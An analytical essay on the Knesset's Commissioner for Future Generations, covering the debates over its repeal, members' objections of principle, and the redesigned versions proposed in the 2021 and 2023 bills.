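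At the same meeting, Zehava Galon said that people in the coalition had very much disliked the office's work on the Arrangements Law and budget transfers, which fits this account. She belonged to the opposition and did not name anyone. But Avigdor Yitzhaki and Dalia Itzik were both there to speak for repeal, and the Knesset's minutes do not show either of them disputing her remark.

Shoham's report to the subcommittee in June 2003 gives a better idea of what might have annoyed people in government. He accepted that planning authorities were slow, but he opposed letting a national infrastructure committee made up only of government representatives decide for itself. On pensions, he said the state had robbed future generations of 137 billion shekels, because today's children would have to cover the pension funds' debts. A finance minister would have disliked hearing such attacks on government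 policy from an official inside parliament.

The railway dispute shows that the other side could also have a reasonable case. In 2006, Shoham called it a very big battle but did not say who had fought against him. When he described it in 2003, Omri Sharon objected that much of the railway's budget had come from the ports' profits. Shoham answered that, according to the data he had received, the railway had not got its proper share for development (minutes of the Knesset subcommittee). The dispute was therefore at least partly about how to pay for railways.

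In 2010 Shoham said that the attempt to close the office grew out of cases in which it had supported a long-term process and hurt people with particular interests. He did not name the people or the cases. Levin replied that this view was the problem, and he rejected the idea that the Commissioner saw what was good for everyone while those who disagreed had only short-term interests. Nitzan Horowitz also suspected that personal matters were behind the earlier repeal bill, but he gave no details either.

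There is little evidence from the ministries themselves, none of which sent anyone to either meeting. The ministerial committee that sets the government's position on members' bills had met the day before the 2006 debate, and Galon said it had not discussed Yitzhaki's bill. Yitzhaki, Galon and Reuven Rivlin agreed that the bill was the Knesset's business. Nissim Zeev said that Yitzhaki was representing the ministers anyway. Yitzhaki, who knew the government from the inside, complained that the Commission was inefficient but did not say that it had obstructed anyone.

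Ackerman and Garma are much surer of the motive. They write that elected officials did not want another body forcing long-term decisions on them, because such decisions would not bring quick political results. They give no source for this, and the Commissioner could not force a decision on anyone. There is decent evidence that the office irritated people who had to get a budget through parliament. The evidence that ministries tried to get rid of the office comes almost entirely from Shoham, who had also worked with several ministries on health and education.

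### The objection in principle

In 2010, Levin told the House Committee that he wanted members to know how a law might affect future generations, and he welcomed forecasts and competing estimates. But he thought only members should decide how to respond, an objection that did not depend on anything the office had done.

Levin's example was Bedouin settlement in the Negev desert. He imagined data showing that Bedouin communities would spread over a very large area unless the state resolved the matter. Taleb el-Sana, an Arab member, would call this excellent, Levin said, because he would see the land as theirs. Levin guessed that Dov Khenin would look for a middle point between the Bedouins' need for space and protection of the environment. Someone else, perhaps Levin himself, would see a danger to Israel's existence. All three could accept the same forecast, so a Commissioner who recommended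 a policy would have to choose between their values. Levin thought voters had elected members to make that choice, and he said members could go home if someone took it away from them.

He agreed that members did not have to follow the Commissioner's advice, but said that a member who disagreed with it started the public debate at a disadvantage. Levin could argue as an equal with Horowitz, but not with "the Oracle of Delphi". A private consultant advises a member behind closed doors, and the member then defends the decision in public, whereas the Commissioner spoke publicly as the head of an official body. People would expect the Commissioner to be someone of great authority, but this unelected person would also bring personal opinions to the job.

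Avraham Michaeli had seen something similar on a public committee chaired by a judge. He said members who disagreed with the judge's written opinion looked inferior. Shoham offered to call the Commissioner an adviser, and said the next one could be a professor of ecology. Levin refused to change the title because he thought it described the job accurately. He also worried that the next Commissioner might be less moderate than Shoham and bring what Levin called "judicial imperialism" into parliament.

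This fear of the courts was central for Moshe Gafni. He said he was happy to have the Knesset's legal advisers, but members also had to consider what the State Comptroller might say and whether the High Court would overturn their decisions. Even after a unanimous vote, he said, members wondered who at the committee table would petition the court. He saw the Commissioner as one more restriction on elected members. He also disliked the word *netziv* in the Hebrew title, and joked that the Knesset could ask the British prime minister to send one. The word was also used for the British High Commissioner who governed Palestine before Israel's independence.

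Gafni denied opposing environmental protection and said he could not remember failing to support an environmental law. He thought members themselves had a duty to consider future generations whenever they made a law.

A 2013 review by Na'ama Teschner for the Research and Information Center suggests that other members shared the objection. In passages quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, Teschner gave members' reasons as the Commission's cost and a feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". The Foundation also quotes an unnamed member who complained that nobody had properly separated giving facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". This member may be Levin, who made a very similar argument. The review supports the idea that power mattered as well as money, but the quoted passages do not show how many members felt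 this way.

### How well the replies met it

Khenin's case for the office began with a weakness in elected politics. He and Horowitz had represented the Knesset at the Copenhagen climate conference in late 2009, where, he said, short-term interests and electoral pressures had kept governments from taking decisions that everyone thought important in principle. Khenin considered these pressures legitimate and expected them to keep deciding most questions, so he wanted someone to present the long-term considerations as well.

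Levin said he was not really disputing the weakness. He and Khenin disagreed about who should respond to it, so the Copenhagen example did little to change his mind. The reply that the advice was not binding also had little effect, because Levin had already accepted that.

Horowitz made a stronger argument when he asked why committees invited experts on health, transport and finance. These experts are unelected and give opinions in public, and their advice often depends on values. Levin had answered the comparison with private consultants, but not this one. He could have replied that a committee usually hears several experts and can compare their advice, while there was only one Commissioner, although the committee would have heard from other people too. Horowitz pointed out that lobbyists for both the north and the south attended debates on the railway, and Naor Yerushalmi added that future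 generations had no lobbyist.

Levin was right that a recommendation needs values as well as facts, but his proposed division of labour is less clear-cut than it sounds, because choosing what to study also involves values. Aharon Ariel Lavie, a researcher at the student union, told him that no research was completely free of positions, including the Center's. Someone has to decide which effects of a bill to study and how far ahead to look. A forecast of the land that Bedouin communities will occupy in 2020 is factual, but choosing to forecast that, rather than how many of their children will have a school nearby, directs members' attention.

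His claim about public disadvantage is plausible, but he gave no example from Shoham's five years. The settlement forecast, the Eilat railway and the less moderate successor were all hypothetical. Rivlin, at least, intended some discomfort, since he saw the law as a way to stand up to members. If an opinion made a short-sighted vote harder to defend, the office was doing its job. Whether this is a fault depends largely on how much one trusts elections to protect people who cannot vote yet.

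Gafni's comparison is weaker, because the High Court can overturn a law and the Commissioner could only criticise one. The more serious worry is that a petitioner might use the Commissioner's opinion in court. Shoham said he had never seen anyone use his opinions against members like this, and that no such case had reached the High Court while he held the post. He admitted that this might have been partly because of his character and his preference for working behind the scenes, so his experience offers only limited reassurance about a successor. Yerushalmi thought the office would help the Knesset in court, since judges would see that members had considered the long term, but he had no case to support this.

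Yachimovich disagreed with critics who thought the office had too much power. She told the House Committee in 2006 that it completely lacked authority, since members had no obligation to take any notice of it. She also said that its work was not built into the legislative process, but this was incorrect because committees had to invite the Commissioner. Members were still free to ignore the Commissioner's opinions, and several made little use of the office. This is compatible with Galon's account, since a small office can annoy the few people running the budget while most of parliament ignores it.

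### Redesigning the post

The compromise that the student union and Life and Environment brought to the committee in 2010 dealt with many of the practical complaints. According to Horowitz, it also stressed that committee chairs would keep their independence. It excluded foreign affairs and defence, but this was a small concession because neither was on the 2001 list. The plan did not meet Levin's main objection, since the Commissioner would still have made recommendations and the proposed public council would have given more unelected people a say in the Commissioner's work.

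In December 2021, a bill by Lasky and colleagues proposed a strong Commissioner. The Knesset's *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ג–2023* (2023), Naama Lazimi's bill from May of that year, instead proposed a council whose head could describe the consequences of a decision but not support or oppose it.

| | 2001 law | 2021 bill | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Give opinions and recommendations | Represent future generations before the Knesset | Set out consequences without taking a position |
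| Time | Chair must allow reasonable time | No such clause | No power to delay or prevent legislation |
| Information | Documents from most publicly audited bodies, with exceptions | Documents from any minister, by a date the Commissioner sets | Whatever the Freedom of Information Law allows, free of charge |
| Reach | Knesset | Knesset | Knesset, government and Supreme Court |
| Who chooses | Speaker, with the House Committee's approval | Speaker, from a public committee's shortlist | President of Israel, from a public committee's shortlist |
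| Term | Five years, renewable | Seven years, once only | Seven years, once only |

The 2021 bill would have strengthened several of the critics' objections. It would have required the Commissioner to be qualified to serve as a Supreme Court judge, although Yitzhaki had questioned the choice of a judge in 2006 and Levin had wanted to keep the courts out of parliament. A retired Supreme Court judge would have chaired the shortlisting committee, and members of the Knesset would have held three of its seven seats. Ministers would have had to hand over any document the Commissioner demanded, and the bill did not repeat the 2001 exception for state security.

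It did have one answer to Yachimovich, which was that the explanatory notes to every bill going to its first reading would have had to describe the bill's effect on future generations. Itzik had similarly asked for the question to be "built in" to legislation, but she wanted this instead of a Commissioner.

Lazimi's 2023 bill comes much closer to meeting Levin's objection. A member who disagreed with a policy would not have to argue against the council's recommendation, because the head's opinions could not favour either side. The bill would also let the council take part in a Supreme Court case with the court's permission. The explanatory notes say this would help the judges and not supervise them. In 2010 Levin had asked Noam Vizner, who ran the student union, whether he would support a commissioner to advise judges. Vizner eventually said it could only help. Levin offered to join the campaign,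 then admitted he was joking and disliked the whole idea.

But the bill is inconsistent. It forbids the council's head to take a position, yet requires the head to represent future generations and to send "recommendations" to the Speaker, the prime minister and the president of the Supreme Court. It is hard to see how anyone could recommend a course of action without favouring it. If the Knesset removed the recommendations, the council would do much the same work as the Research and Information Center, except that it could choose its own subjects and would also serve ministers and judges. It would have a weaker right to information than the Commissioner had in 2001.

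Ackerman and Garma would move the office out of the Knesset and put it directly under the prime minister. Their commission could draw up national plans for education, health, the environment, transport and employment, and require ministries to follow them. Levin's argument about members of parliament would then largely no longer apply, but the office would have far more power over ministries than Shoham ever had. Ackerman and Garma blame what went wrong on governments that think only about the short term, yet under their proposal the prime minister would have to approve the commission's goals. They also want the commission to be free of political influence, but do not explain how it could be.

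Members kept trying to bring the idea back. Miki Haimovich tabled bills similar to the one from Lasky and colleagues in the two previous Knessets. Boaz Toporovsky tabled the same text as Lazimi's twice, and Alon Tal tabled it once. Tal also sponsored the 2021 bill, so he would apparently have accepted either a strong Commissioner or a council that did not issue opinions. None of the earlier bills had become law by 29 May 2023, when Lazimi tabled hers.
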